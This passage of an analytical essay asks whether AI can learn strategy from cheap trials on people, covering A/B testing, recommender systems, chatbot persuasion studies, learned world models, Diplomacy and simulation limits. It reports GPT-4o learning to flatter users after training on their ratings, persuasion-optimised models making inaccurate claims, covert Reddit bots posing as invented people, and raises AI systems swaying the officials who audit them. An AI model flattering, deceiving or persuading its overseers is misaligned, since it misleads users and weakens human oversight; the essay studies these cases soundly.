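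When all players improve equally, their results against each other don't show it, which is a serious problem for measuring skill but a smaller one for learning. AlphaZero's average score against itself was zero from its first random games to its last superhuman ones, because the same network played both sides. It still improved, and DeepMind could see this by testing it against Stockfish. A firm has no such outside check. If it and its competitors all improve equally, its market share stays the same, and it cannot compete against the companies of ten years ago to measure its progress.

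An AI can therefore learn unknown but fixed rules if it has enough resources, and the resources needed for small games have fallen very fast. When a rule is vague, nobody can be certain how it will be applied in a case that has not been decided, but people face the same limit, so an AI could still give better advice than they do. An AI can also learn how people react to a policy if their reactions are steady, but this is often slow because the policy has to stay in place long enough for people to adjust to it. Rivals who keep learning are a barrier in principle, since there may be no final strategy to find, though an AI that adapted faster than they did could still stay ahead.

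## Where trial and error on people already happens

Companies already run enormous numbers of cheap, repeatable and clearly scored trials on people. Because institutions consist of people, this counts against premise 2 of the critics' argument, that institutions do not offer such trials.

### Experiments on website visitors

In an *online controlled experiment*, or A/B test, a website randomly assigns each visitor to one of two versions of a page. This works like the price trial in the chain of shops, but with visitors in place of shops, and a large website has far more visitors than any chain has shops.

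Suppose 5% of visitors buy something. With 800 visitors in each group, the standard error of the comparison is about 1.1 percentage points, so the company could not tell 5% from 5.1%. With a million in each group, the standard error is about 0.03 points, and the company could clearly detect that difference. The company also doesn't need to make anyone forget the old page, because new visitors keep arriving.

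Companies such as Amazon, Google and Netflix run thousands to tens of thousands of these experiments a year, according to Kohavi, Tang and Xu in *Introduction and Motivation*, a chapter of their textbook on the method. Most of the ideas they test bring no improvement. Kohavi and Dmitriev (2016) report that about a third of the changes tested at Microsoft helped, a third made no clear difference and a third did harm. According to Stitch Fix's *The Sobering Truth about the Impact of your Business Ideas* (2021), nine in ten ideas at the travel site Booking.com failed to improve the company's measures, and Google reported a failure rate as high as 96.1%. GrowthBook's *Designing AB Testing Experiments for Long Term Growth* attributes Microsoft's better record partly to the work of refining ideas before testing them.

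These failures are good evidence that trials on people can teach something that experience does not, because the people who proposed the changes knew their products well and were still wrong most of the time.

A low success rate also makes the results less reliable. A common standard of testing mistakes 2.5% of useless changes for improvements and detects 80% of real improvements. If a share s of all ideas really help, the share of apparent successes that are false is

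0.025(1 − s) / (0.025(1 − s) + 0.8s)

The share of apparent improvements in A/B tests that are false positives is about 6% when a third of the ideas tested work and 22% when a tenth do. A company can tolerate that if the mistake is a badly placed button, which it can move again the next week.

### Recommendation systems

People still think up most of the changes in A/B tests, but recommendation systems, which choose the videos, articles or products each visitor sees, can generate their own trials. Companies tune these systems with experiments, as Kohavi notes in *Online Controlled Experiments*, and some of the systems also learn directly from clicks.

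Lihong Li and colleagues at Yahoo described an early method in 2010. For each visitor, the program gave every available news article a score:

score = estimated chance of a click + α × uncertainty of the estimate

It then showed the article with the highest score. The second term pushed the program to try articles it had little data on, and α set how strongly. The program updated its estimates after each visit. On records of more than 33 million events from Yahoo's front page, the method got 12.5% more clicks than a standard one that ignored who the visitor was.

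Yahoo's program treated every visit as a separate episode. A later YouTube system, described by Minmin Chen and colleagues in 2019, used reinforcement learning in a fuller sense. The state was a summary of what the user had done so far, the action was a recommendation from millions of videos, and the reward included what the user watched over the next few hours. In live experiments, the method improved on YouTube's previous system.

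People have served as a training environment for years, but the systems trained this way choose the next video or headline and get feedback within hours.

### Training a chatbot on changed minds

Persuasion is closer to strategy, because the other person can argue back. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 UK adults discuss politics with one of 19 language models. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with the model, which argued for the statement, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured the effect by comparing the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

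They then trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. In new conversations, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and this *reward model* picked the one with the highest predicted effect. At nine minutes each, the 56,283 conversations would have taken nearly a year one after another. They ran in parallel, so all three of the researchers' experiments took only about five months.

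The training worked better for some models than others. Hackenburg and colleagues found that it added 2.3 points to an average shift of 7.3 with two of Meta's open Llama models. The smaller Llama's shift rose from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. For commercial models, the average gain was only 0.6 points on a shift of 9.8, perhaps because their drafts were so alike that the reward model had little to choose from. When the researchers instead trained the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, they found no clear gain, so the scores from real people evidently contained information that the successful examples alone did not.

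This was still a modest form of trial and error. The reward model chose between drafts without changing the model that wrote them, and the researchers collected data and trained on it only once. AlphaZero repeated both steps for hours. Nobody has published results from a chatbot that repeated them with people for thousands of rounds.

Selecting the most persuasive replies reduced the Llama models' share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. A simple instruction to argue with facts and evidence was the most persuasive of the eight strategies the researchers tried, but it reduced accuracy much more, from 78% to 62% of claims in the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinion by 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate.

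The falsehoods do not seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. The UK AI Security Institute's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model making many claims may run out of reliable ones. Nothing in the training discouraged unreliable claims, because the reward was based on changing people's minds, regardless of accuracy.

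### Against debate champions and fundraisers

A year later, some of the same researchers tested whether AI could beat expert persuaders, including elite debaters and professional canvassers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten policy issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

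| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| The best of 1,154 tournament entrants | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters for about eight hours. The debaters practised against the AI, saw how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and could look up what the AI would have written at any stage. They improved by about one point, which could have been chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

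The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Its advantage therefore seems to come mostly from the volume of information rather than a deeper understanding of how to handle people. This result matters less in practice than it might appear, because nobody outside an experiment has to slow an AI down.

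In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21 pence on average and the canvassers by about 7. At least for written conversation, this undermines Narayanan and Kapoor's broader view that trained people are already close to the limit of persuasion. It is weaker evidence against their prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, because giving a few pence to a good cause is hardly acting against one's interests in the sense they meant.

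When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

The contest favoured the AI in some ways. Everyone communicated in writing with strangers, whereas canvassers and politicians often rely on their voice, their presence or an existing relationship. The human persuaders could not paste in prepared answers. The audience were paid volunteers, and people who aren't paid may not stay for a 14-minute argument about policy.

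These models had no special training in persuasion. The researchers gave them instructions based on what had worked in the earlier experiments. The rest of their skill came from general ability, perhaps helped by any user feedback used in their original training. The result is therefore evidence that AI can surpass experts at a social skill, but only weak evidence that it does so by learning from mass trials on people.

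### Learning to flatter

OpenAI has trained models directly on its users' reactions, with a result it did not want. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that reached ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April 2025. Training already rewarded qualities such as correctness and safety, and the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The new model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions.

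OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had together caused this by weakening the reward that had kept flattery in check. Before the launch, automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour seemed slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update.

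The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it relied largely on the same kind of approval as the new reward. A model that has learned to please people will do well on a test that measures whether they are pleased. OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. This familiar problem of optimizing for a proxy arose in an ordinary product update.

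The episode also shows how easily a software change can be reversed. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the Sunday and began restoring the old version on the Monday, which took about a day. But the mistake had spread quickly too, because about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Restoring the old version could not undo any decisions people had made on the model's advice.

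### An experiment without consent

The participants in both persuasion studies had agreed to take part in research. Between November 2024 and March 2025, however, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts to post arguments on r/ChangeMyView without asking the forum's users for consent. People use this Reddit forum to invite others to challenge their opinions, and they award a "delta" to a commenter who changes their mind, so the forum already has a way to score persuasion.

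The draft paper *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes a system that wrote 16 possible replies to each post and had a language model pick the best. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts and analysed the 478 that nobody later deleted. Replies based on the post alone earned a delta 17% of the time. When the AI also guessed the poster's age, sex, politics and other traits from past comments, the rate was 18%. Replies from a model trained to imitate comments that had earned deltas succeeded 9% of the time. Human commenters succeeded about 3% of the time.

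The comparison with humans is weaker than it looks, because the researchers did not randomly assign posts to AI or human commenters, and they discarded more than half of the posts. A delta is also a public courtesy, not only a sign of a changed mind. The AI accounts had another advantage over honest commenters because they could invent life stories. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that they posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others.

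The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, and the accounts linked to it lost access to Reddit. The university's ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning but initially defended publication because it considered the insights important and the risks minimal. Reddit then issued "formal legal demands", according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. A university spokesperson told Engadget that the researchers had decided not to publish (*Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*, 2025).

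Public reaction can clearly limit trials on people, but in this case it came after the researchers had collected their data. The bots posted for about four months, and the researchers wrote that no user had ever voiced a suspicion that AI was behind the comments. The threat of exposure is likely to deter a university more than a covert propaganda operation, which doesn't want to publish and has no ethics committee.

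Secret trials can also spoil the environment where they take place. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether people on the forum would still trust that they were not talking to bots. If users stop trusting strangers' arguments, the next learner will face people who respond differently from those in the records.

### Which decisions allow cheap trials

All of these systems got plentiful feedback because the exchanges were short, there were many roughly similar people to test on, one number measured success, and a single mistake did little harm. In the earlier formula for years of learning, N × T / k, short exchanges keep T small and a large population makes k large. An agreed measure keeps N down because the learner can compare results across thousands of people. Small harms matter because people and regulators will tolerate many trials at once only if each seems harmless.

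Some decisions by institutions meet all four conditions, but the most important ones tend not to.

| Decision | Short wait | Many similar cases | One agreed measure | Small harm per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of a tax reminder | Weeks | Yes | Yes: payment by the deadline | Yes |
| An online shop's layout | Days | Yes | Mostly: sales, though annoyance may show later | Yes |
| A job-training scheme | Years | Thousands of people, fewer schemes | Partly: employment or earnings | Moderate |
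| Entering a foreign market | About five years | No | Not if the directors disagree | No |
| A central bank's interest rate | A year or more | One economy | Disputed: inflation against jobs | No |

An institution can sometimes test part of a large decision separately. Before building a factory, the kitchen-appliance firm could advertise its kettles online in the neighbouring country and try different prices and descriptions on thousands of shoppers. Within a month it would know a good deal about demand, though still very little about what the established company would do once the factory opened.

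### From persuading individuals to moving institutions

An AI might not need trials on whole institutions if it could achieve its goal by persuading the people in them. Elections are the simplest case, since the result is a sum of individual votes. But a voter has to receive a message before accepting it, so Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) separate these two steps when they compare chatbots with ordinary campaigning.

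If chatbots held conversations like those in the 2026 study with 5% of the electorate, and the effect some months later was the 1.9 points measured at the follow-up, average opinion would move by about 0.1 points. Conversations held the day before the vote might move it by 0.6 points, which could decide a close election. But if the other side used the same chatbots, much of the effect might cancel out.

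In a small group, a modest advantage with individuals can become a large one. Among participants in the 2026 study who at first opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, against 24% to 34% of those who talked to people. Imagine a board of nine directors who all oppose a plan and decide by majority. If each director independently comes round with probability p, the chance of winning at least five is

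Σ C(9, j) pʲ (1 − p)⁹⁻ʲ, summed from j = 5 to 9

where C(9, j) is the number of ways to choose j directors out of nine. With p at 48% the plan passes about 45% of the time. With p at 30%, a typical figure for the human persuaders, it passes only about 10% of the time. If the board had to be unanimous, even the AI would succeed less than once in 700 attempts, so the institution's rules matter as much as the persuader's skill.

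Real directors would probably be harder to win over than in this calculation. They know the subject, have staff to check claims, and talk to one another, so one sceptic may persuade several who had wavered to return to their original view. In the 2026 study, the AI still led among people who knew more about the issue, but by 5.4 points rather than 7.0.

The danger is greater when a decision rests with one or two people who work mostly through text. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that AI systems might influence the judgement of the humans who audit them. An official who approves an AI system's requests by reading its written explanations would be in much the same position as a participant in these experiments, but the conversations could continue daily for years. Nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations build up a lasting effect.

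Persuasion is also only part of strategy. In all these experiments, people told the AI what to argue for and gave it someone to argue with. The appliance firm would have to decide whether to approach the big shops before or after the government, what to offer each, and when to give up. An AI trained on millions of conversations might write an excellent pitch to a shop's head buyer, but the country may have only ten such buyers, who remember what the firm promised last year and may talk to each other.

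## First reply: practise in a learned model of people

The kitchen-appliance firm cannot replay its market entry, but it might be able to simulate it repeatedly. A *learned model*, also called a world model, is a simulator that researchers fit to data rather than write from known rules. If they could build a good enough model of shoppers, rivals and officials, an AI system could practise in it with instant resets and quick results, much as AlphaZero practised using the rules of chess. Premise 3 of the critics' argument, that nothing can replace huge numbers of cheap real trials, would then be false.

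Researchers collect records of what happened in many situations and train a network to predict what comes next. A learner then practises inside this model by reinforcement learning. Finally, the researchers must test the learner's policy outside the model, because a high score inside the model may come from skill or from a fault in the model.

### Learning Minecraft from recordings

One of the clearest demonstrations uses a learned model of a video game rather than of people. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, a Google DeepMind system that learned to find diamonds in Minecraft without playing the game. A player starts with nothing and has to gather materials and make a series of better and better tools before reaching a diamond. This takes experienced people about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

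Dreamer 4 learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. It first learned to predict each frame of video from the earlier frames and the player's actions. Then it learned to imitate the players and to predict when they would complete a task. Finally, it practised inside its own predictions. Starting from a recorded moment, it chose actions and predicted the frames that would follow, and reinforcement learning strengthened the choices that led to predicted success.

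The researchers then ran Dreamer 4 in the real game for 1,000 hour-long episodes, each in a new world. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of episodes, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found diamonds in 0.7%, or about seven episodes. A system that started from a large pretrained model but learned only by imitating the players made an iron pickaxe in 11%. Practice inside Dreamer 4's learned model helped most at the hardest stages. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that an earlier Dreamer found diamonds in every training run, but each run lasted 100 million steps of live play.

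Hafner and colleagues supplied the overall plan by prompting the agent with a fixed sequence of intermediate tasks. With their discount factor, the earlier formula gives an effective horizon of about 17 seconds, far less than the 20 minutes it takes to get a diamond. The prompts let the agent bridge that gap. A system learning strategy would have to work out such a sequence for itself.

Another finding is more encouraging for modelling institutions. When the researchers gave the model all the video, with the players' actions for only 100 hours of it, the model still got 85% of the benefit of having every action, by one measure of how accurate its predicted frames were. Outsiders can often see what happened to a company without knowing which decisions led to it, so a method that needs few records of decisions would be useful.

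### Partners who do not play like people

Minecraft's rules stay the same whatever the player does, but a model of an institution has to include other people. The easiest way to model them is self-play, which uses copies of the learner in their place.

This works in chess because an opponent's mistakes can only help. Carroll, Shah and colleagues show why it can fail elsewhere with two small games in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). In the competitive game, the program expects a perfect opponent and picks an option that guarantees 3 points. If the opponent makes a mistake, the program gets 7. In the cooperative game, the program expects a perfect partner and picks an option that could earn them both 8 points. If the partner makes a mistake, they get 1, the worst possible result.

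Carroll and colleagues tested the idea in a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns the team 20 points. The researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens and trained networks to imitate the players. One program then practised with one of these networks, while others practised with copies of themselves or with a group of AI agents.

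Sixty people each played with one type of program in all five kitchens. The program that had practised with the imitation person did better than the others in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. In a kitchen where the cooks have to move in a ring, the self-play programs would usually go only one way round and kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

The imitation people were crude. They sometimes got stuck, for example by walking into each other, and the researchers had to make them take a random action when this happened. Practising with them was still better than practising with a copy. This may be because an erratic partner exposes a program to more situations, whether or not the partner behaves like a person. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, but suggested training a single program on many different kitchens to find out.

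Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, have since combined many kitchens with many partners. They trained a group of programs by self-play in randomly generated kitchens and kept half-trained copies, so that the group included both weak and strong players. A new program then learned to cooperate with all of them and to predict the next state of the game, which it could do well only by predicting what its partner would do. In tests with 73 people in two kitchens it had not trained in, it scored higher than five other methods.

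So a learner may be able to prepare for people without any human data, if its practice is varied enough. But Zhang and colleagues did not compare their program with one that had practised with an imitation person, so it is unclear how much human data would have helped.

A varied set of partners can also leave out some of the ways people behave. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where tomato soup takes many extra moves. Partners trained only to score points all cook onion soup, and a program that had practised with them ruined the tomato soup its human partner was trying to make. A rival whose owner cares more about jobs in his home town than about profit could surprise the appliance firm's AI in the same way.

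### Negotiating in Diplomacy

Diplomacy, a board game about alliances, is closer to politics. Seven players negotiate in private and then move at the same time, and nobody has to keep a promise. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) explain in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that when cooperation matters, self-play is not guaranteed to find a strategy that works with people, even with unlimited computing power, because copies of an AI playing each other may settle on customs that people do not share.

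DORA, a program that learned the no-message version of Diplomacy purely by self-play, had this problem. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) reports that DORA was superhuman in a two-player version of the game. In the full game, one DORA did no better than average against six programs trained on human games, and one human-trained program lost badly to six DORAs. In both cases, the lone program was playing by customs that the other six didn't follow.

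Bakhtin and colleagues at Meta built a program called Cicero, which learned from records of 125,261 human games, 40,408 of them with messages. It also used self-play, but with a penalty for departing from human habits. In its calculations, each player tries to maximise

U = u − λ · D(π, τ)

Here u is the player's expected score under policy π, τ is a policy that imitates people, and D measures how far π is from τ. With a large λ the player behaves like a typical person, and with a small one it pursues the highest score. According to *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), earlier work had shown that planning with such a penalty could predict human moves at least as well as pure imitation and play much better.

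Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people who did not know it was a program. Its average score was 25.8%, against 12.4% for its opponents. An equal share among seven players would be about 14%. It ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. Players had only five minutes to negotiate each turn, and Cicero did not account for how its messages might affect relationships later in the game.

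In Overcooked and Diplomacy, the researchers had to model only the people, because they already had exact rules for the kitchen and the board. The appliance firm would have to model much of its market too.

### A redistribution rule put to the vote

DeepMind has tested the method on something closer to an institution. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained an AI to design a rule for sharing money and then let people vote on it.

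Four players receive coins in each of ten rounds and decide how many to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule determines how it is shared out. One player gets ten coins a round, and the other three each get an equal amount, ranging from two to ten. If the fund is shared equally, a player gets back only 0.4 coins for each coin contributed, and so ends up with more by keeping the coins and letting the others contribute.

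Training the AI on live players would have taken too long and cost too much, so the researchers built virtual ones. They recorded people playing, which gave them roughly 4,000 sets of data, and trained networks to imitate how those people played and voted. They then used reinforcement learning to search for the rule that would win the most votes from these virtual players. They tested the rule on real people, used the new data to improve the virtual players, and repeated the process.

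In the final test, 2,508 new participants played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under one of three traditional rules. They then voted for the rule they wanted to play under again, for real money. The table compares the payouts under the traditional rules when a rich player contributes five of ten coins and three poor players each contribute both of their coins. The 11 coins in the fund grow to 17.6.

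| Traditional rule | Payout to the rich player | Payout to each poor player | Vote for the AI's rule instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 | 66.2% |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 | 60.8% |
| In proportion to the fraction of their own coins that players contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 | 54.5% |

The AI's rule was most like the last of these, but it returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins. In the most unequal games, voters had no clear preference between the two rules.

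Koster and colleagues also trained a second AI on virtual players that maximised their own earnings instead of imitating people. Of 736 new participants, 57.2% preferred the rule based on human data. When players started out unequal, the second AI paid most of the fund to the three poorer players, who could outvote the rich one. With real people this failed, because the rich player soon stopped contributing and everyone ended up with less. The two rules were about equally popular when all four players started out equal, so the human data made a difference when they started out unequal.

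The AI's rule also won 63.3% of the votes against rules designed by 61 experienced human players. The researchers had trained these players for about an hour to share out the fund and paid them £2 for every vote they won.

This is good evidence that a policy trained on simulated people can work on real ones, and even do better than a person would. But the institution was a tiny game that lasted 20 to 30 minutes, paid participants at most £8, and let them influence one another only through their contributions. Real citizens who dislike a tax can also hire accountants, form a party or leave the country. Koster and colleagues say their results do not support government by AI, and they recommend the method only for designing policies that elected people would then decide on.

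A later experiment required the AI to look further ahead. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), the AI divided a common pool among four players, who could keep their share or return some of it. Whatever they returned grew by 40%, but if they returned too little, the pool emptied and the game ended. The researchers trained virtual players on several hundred human games played under simple rules, then used those virtual players to train the AI to maximise what everyone kept over the whole game.

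Forty groups of real people played under the AI's policy for up to 40 rounds. They earned about 150% more than groups under the best of three simple rules, and they shared it more equally. The AI's policy often stopped giving a player money, but only briefly. The best simple rule gave players money in proportion to what they had just returned. Anyone who returned nothing was therefore excluded for the rest of the game, and no game under that rule ended with all four players still taking part.

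The virtual players' results closely matched those of the real players, even under the AI's policy, which nobody in the training data had experienced. This matters because a learned model is useful for strategy only if it can predict how people will respond to something new. The policy was new only in a limited way, since players still received money and decided how much to return. Simulations with the virtual players also predicted that games under the AI would last 271 rounds on average if nobody stopped them, far beyond the 40 rounds that the real groups played.

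### Language models as simulated people

DeepMind's researchers needed hundreds or thousands of human games to imitate people in one simple setting. A language model is trained on text about people in a vast number of settings, so it might imitate them even in situations where nobody has collected data.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, tested this on 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer asked each of them about their life and opinions for about two hours. The participants then filled in surveys, played games for money and took part in five experiments. The researchers gave a language model information about one person at a time and asked it to answer as that person would. They have since revised the study, using Claude Opus 5.5 as the language model.

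| Information given to the model | Match with the person's survey answers |
|---|---|
| None: always guess the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Age, sex, race and similar facts | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and answers to other survey questions | 72.8% |
| The same person, asked again two weeks later | 79.5% |

Simulations given the most information matched people's answers about 92% as well as the people matched their own earlier answers. Those built from interviews alone reached 87%. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) gives 85% for the original version of the study. Simulations built from basic facts were hardly better than guessing.

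A simulation of a particular person is often called a *digital twin*. The twins were much worse at predicting what people did in games with real money, such as the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose whether to cooperate or betray the other. When people played again after two weeks, their choices differed from the first time by 0.21 on average, on the researchers' scale. The twins' predictions were off by 0.27 with only basic facts and by 0.29 with the interview and survey, so the two-hour interview did not help. The twins also made more calculated, profit-maximising choices than people do.

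These games are the part of the study most like strategy, so the result is strong evidence against using today's twins as training partners. A redistribution rule trained on them might repeat the mistake of DeepMind's second AI, which treated everyone as financially self-interested. Park and colleagues also found that simulated people exaggerate the effects of experiments. The extra information closed only about 46% of the gap between simulated and real effects. A learner that practised on simulated people would therefore tend to overestimate its own influence.

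Simulations of whole populations can be accurate for ordinary survey questions. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports that a model trained on survey data predicted the direction of differences between groups correctly 84.3% of the time, against 76.8% for a statistical model. For unseen questions from types of survey it had trained on, about 4.5% of its predicted answers would have to change to match the real distribution, against 5.1% for the statistical model. The training evidently helped most with familiar material, since on entirely new questions the model's error was 4.7%, against 3.7% and 3.3% for two comparison systems.

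An error of 4% or 5% would be small enough for many business decisions. But each person in a survey gives one answer, whereas a strategist needs to know how people will respond to one move after another for years.

### How small errors grow

Errors can accumulate over a long simulation. Suppose that at every step there is a probability ε that the model departs from what would really have happened, and that it never gets back on track. By step t, the chance that it has gone wrong is at most about εt. If the learner can earn at most one point per step, the errors in its expected score over H steps add up to at most about

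ε(1 + 2 + … + H) ≈ εH² / 2

The highest possible score is H, so the worst-case error as a share of that maximum is about εH/2. With a 1% error per step, this is 5% over 10 steps and 50% over 100. The simple sum overstates the 100-step error, because a simulation can go wrong for the first time only once. The exact worst case is about 37%.

If the appliance firm simulated its five years month by month, the simulation would take 60 steps, and the simple formula would give a worst-case error of 30%. An error that large could easily hide the difference between building a factory and buying the local maker. Simulating year by year would take only five steps, but a whole year is much harder to predict than a month.

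Real errors are usually smaller than the worst case, because some cancel out and people often return to their usual habits. Developers can also limit how much errors build up. Dreamer 4 starts each imagined stretch from a real recorded moment, so errors do not carry over from one stretch to the next, and it estimates the rewards beyond the end of the stretch instead of simulating them. Hafner and colleagues also changed how the model generates video, because the usual method let subtle errors accumulate from frame to frame. Still, the model's memory covers only 9.6 seconds of play, and objects in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason.

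### How training finds the model's mistakes

The calculation above applies even to a learner that behaves normally. Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because it favours actions that the model overrates, as it does with a surrogate index.

Suppose the firm builds a virtual rival from records in which nobody ever sold a kettle for less than 15 euros. If the learner tries 9 euros, the virtual rival may react unrealistically, for example by leaving the market at once. The learner then makes an enormous simulated profit, and training reinforces the price cut. The learner can also learn a series of moves that each depend on a different error in the virtual rival.

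Carroll and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning will exploit the errors that a model trained to imitate people makes in unfamiliar situations. They also tried a program that planned its moves in Overcooked by predicting its partner's. It did well with an exact model of that partner, but with a model of a slightly different one it got stuck in loops, and in some cases it did much worse than programs that had never used a human model.

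The usual safeguard is to keep the learner close to what people have done. Cicero and Dreamer 4 both use a penalty for departing from recorded human behaviour, which keeps them in situations where their models are fairly reliable. But the penalty also discourages original strategies. AlphaZero became superhuman partly because nothing tied it to human play. A firm's AI with a strong penalty might be an excellent but conventional manager. If the penalty were weak, the AI might act where its model is unreliable and, for example, sell kettles for 9 euros.

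Developers can also try the new policy in the real world and correct the model with the results. Carroll and colleagues recommend this, and Democratic AI did it, with a new set of half-hour games for each correction. The appliance firm might need five years for each correction, and the rival may have changed its habits by then. A learned model can therefore greatly reduce the number of real trials, N in the earlier formula, but it needs some to stay accurate.

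### The data a simulator needs

The journalist Timothy Lee makes this a general objection in Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*. He was answering a reader, Isaac King, who had argued that the real world, like chess, follows fixed rules (the laws of physics), so an AI could simulate the world and learn from the simulation.

Lee accepts that training in simulation works for simple physical tasks. OpenAI's robotic hand learned in simulation to solve a Rubik's Cube, with some caveats, because the simulation only had to be good enough for the skill to carry over. He thinks the difficulty rises steeply as tasks get more complex, and his main example is the self-driving car company Waymo. By 2021 its software had driven 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation, about 25,000 times as far as a typical American drives in a lifetime. Its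 cars had far fewer crashes than the average driver, but they still had trouble with unusual traffic and police officers' directions, and they did not carry passengers on freeways without a human driver. Lee argues that a program would have to simulate a police officer's brain to properly simulate the officer directing traffic.

Waymo could at least check its simulator against millions of miles of real driving. Lee's other main example is a Chinese government that wants an AI to plan an invasion of Taiwan. The simulator would need accurate information about the location of Taiwan's troops, any secret weapons Taiwan or its allies had, morale on both sides, and whether the American public would support intervention. China cannot deduce these facts with any amount of computing power, and it cannot stage a series of practice invasions to collect the data.

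A version of this problem arises even when engineers simulate a rocket rather than people. They have to decide what to leave out, and they may leave out the thing that will make the rocket fail, such as fuel sloshing in a tank. If they knew enough to include it, they could probably have avoided the failure anyway. Lee concludes that for many problems a good simulator cannot replace real data, because building one requires that data first.

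His details about Waymo are out of date, since the company began taking passengers on freeways in 2025. But by then it had also collected far more real driving data, so its progress doesn't show how much the simulator contributed.

A 2025 paper from Apple, *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, gives a more direct answer. It describes a driving program that learned entirely by sharing simulated roads with copies of itself. The program used no human driving data, yet it did better than earlier systems on several standard tests, some of which used recordings of real traffic. Driving requires cooperation, so the program could have developed customs of its own, as DORA did. Roads and traffic lights probably helped prevent this, because they leave drivers much less room to invent customs than Diplomacy leaves its players. The tests also took place in simulation and didn't require the program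 to follow a police officer's instructions.

So Lee is right that a simulator needs real data, but it may need much less real data than it replaces. Waymo's software drove about 1,000 simulated miles for every real one. The data also don't have to come from the exact situation being simulated. In DeepMind's common-pool experiment, virtual players predicted how people would behave under a policy that was new to the virtual players.

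Missing facts are less of an obstacle than Lee suggests, because human generals do not know them either. An AI could practise against thousands of possible versions of Taiwan that differ in troop numbers, weapons and morale. It could then look for a plan that works in most of them and learn which facts are most worth finding out. Zhang and colleagues' program prepared for unknown partners in a similar way. But this works only if the real case resembles one the designers thought of, and Lee's rocket shows how easily designers can miss something.

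The US military faces this problem. In *Risk Assessment of Reinforcement Learning AI Systems*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Bunch, Hou and colleagues (2024) looked at whether reinforcement learning systems could help commanders with large operations. They found that broader tasks need more data and simulation, and that all but fairly narrow uses may need more than the Department of Defense can supply. They recommend starting with smaller problems and building up.

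The appliance firm could do the same. It could build a fairly good model of its shoppers, because there are millions of them and they make similar choices every day. But it has only one established rival, which has faced a serious challenger perhaps twice in its history, so a model of that rival would be mostly guesswork.

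## Second reply: learn from records of what people did

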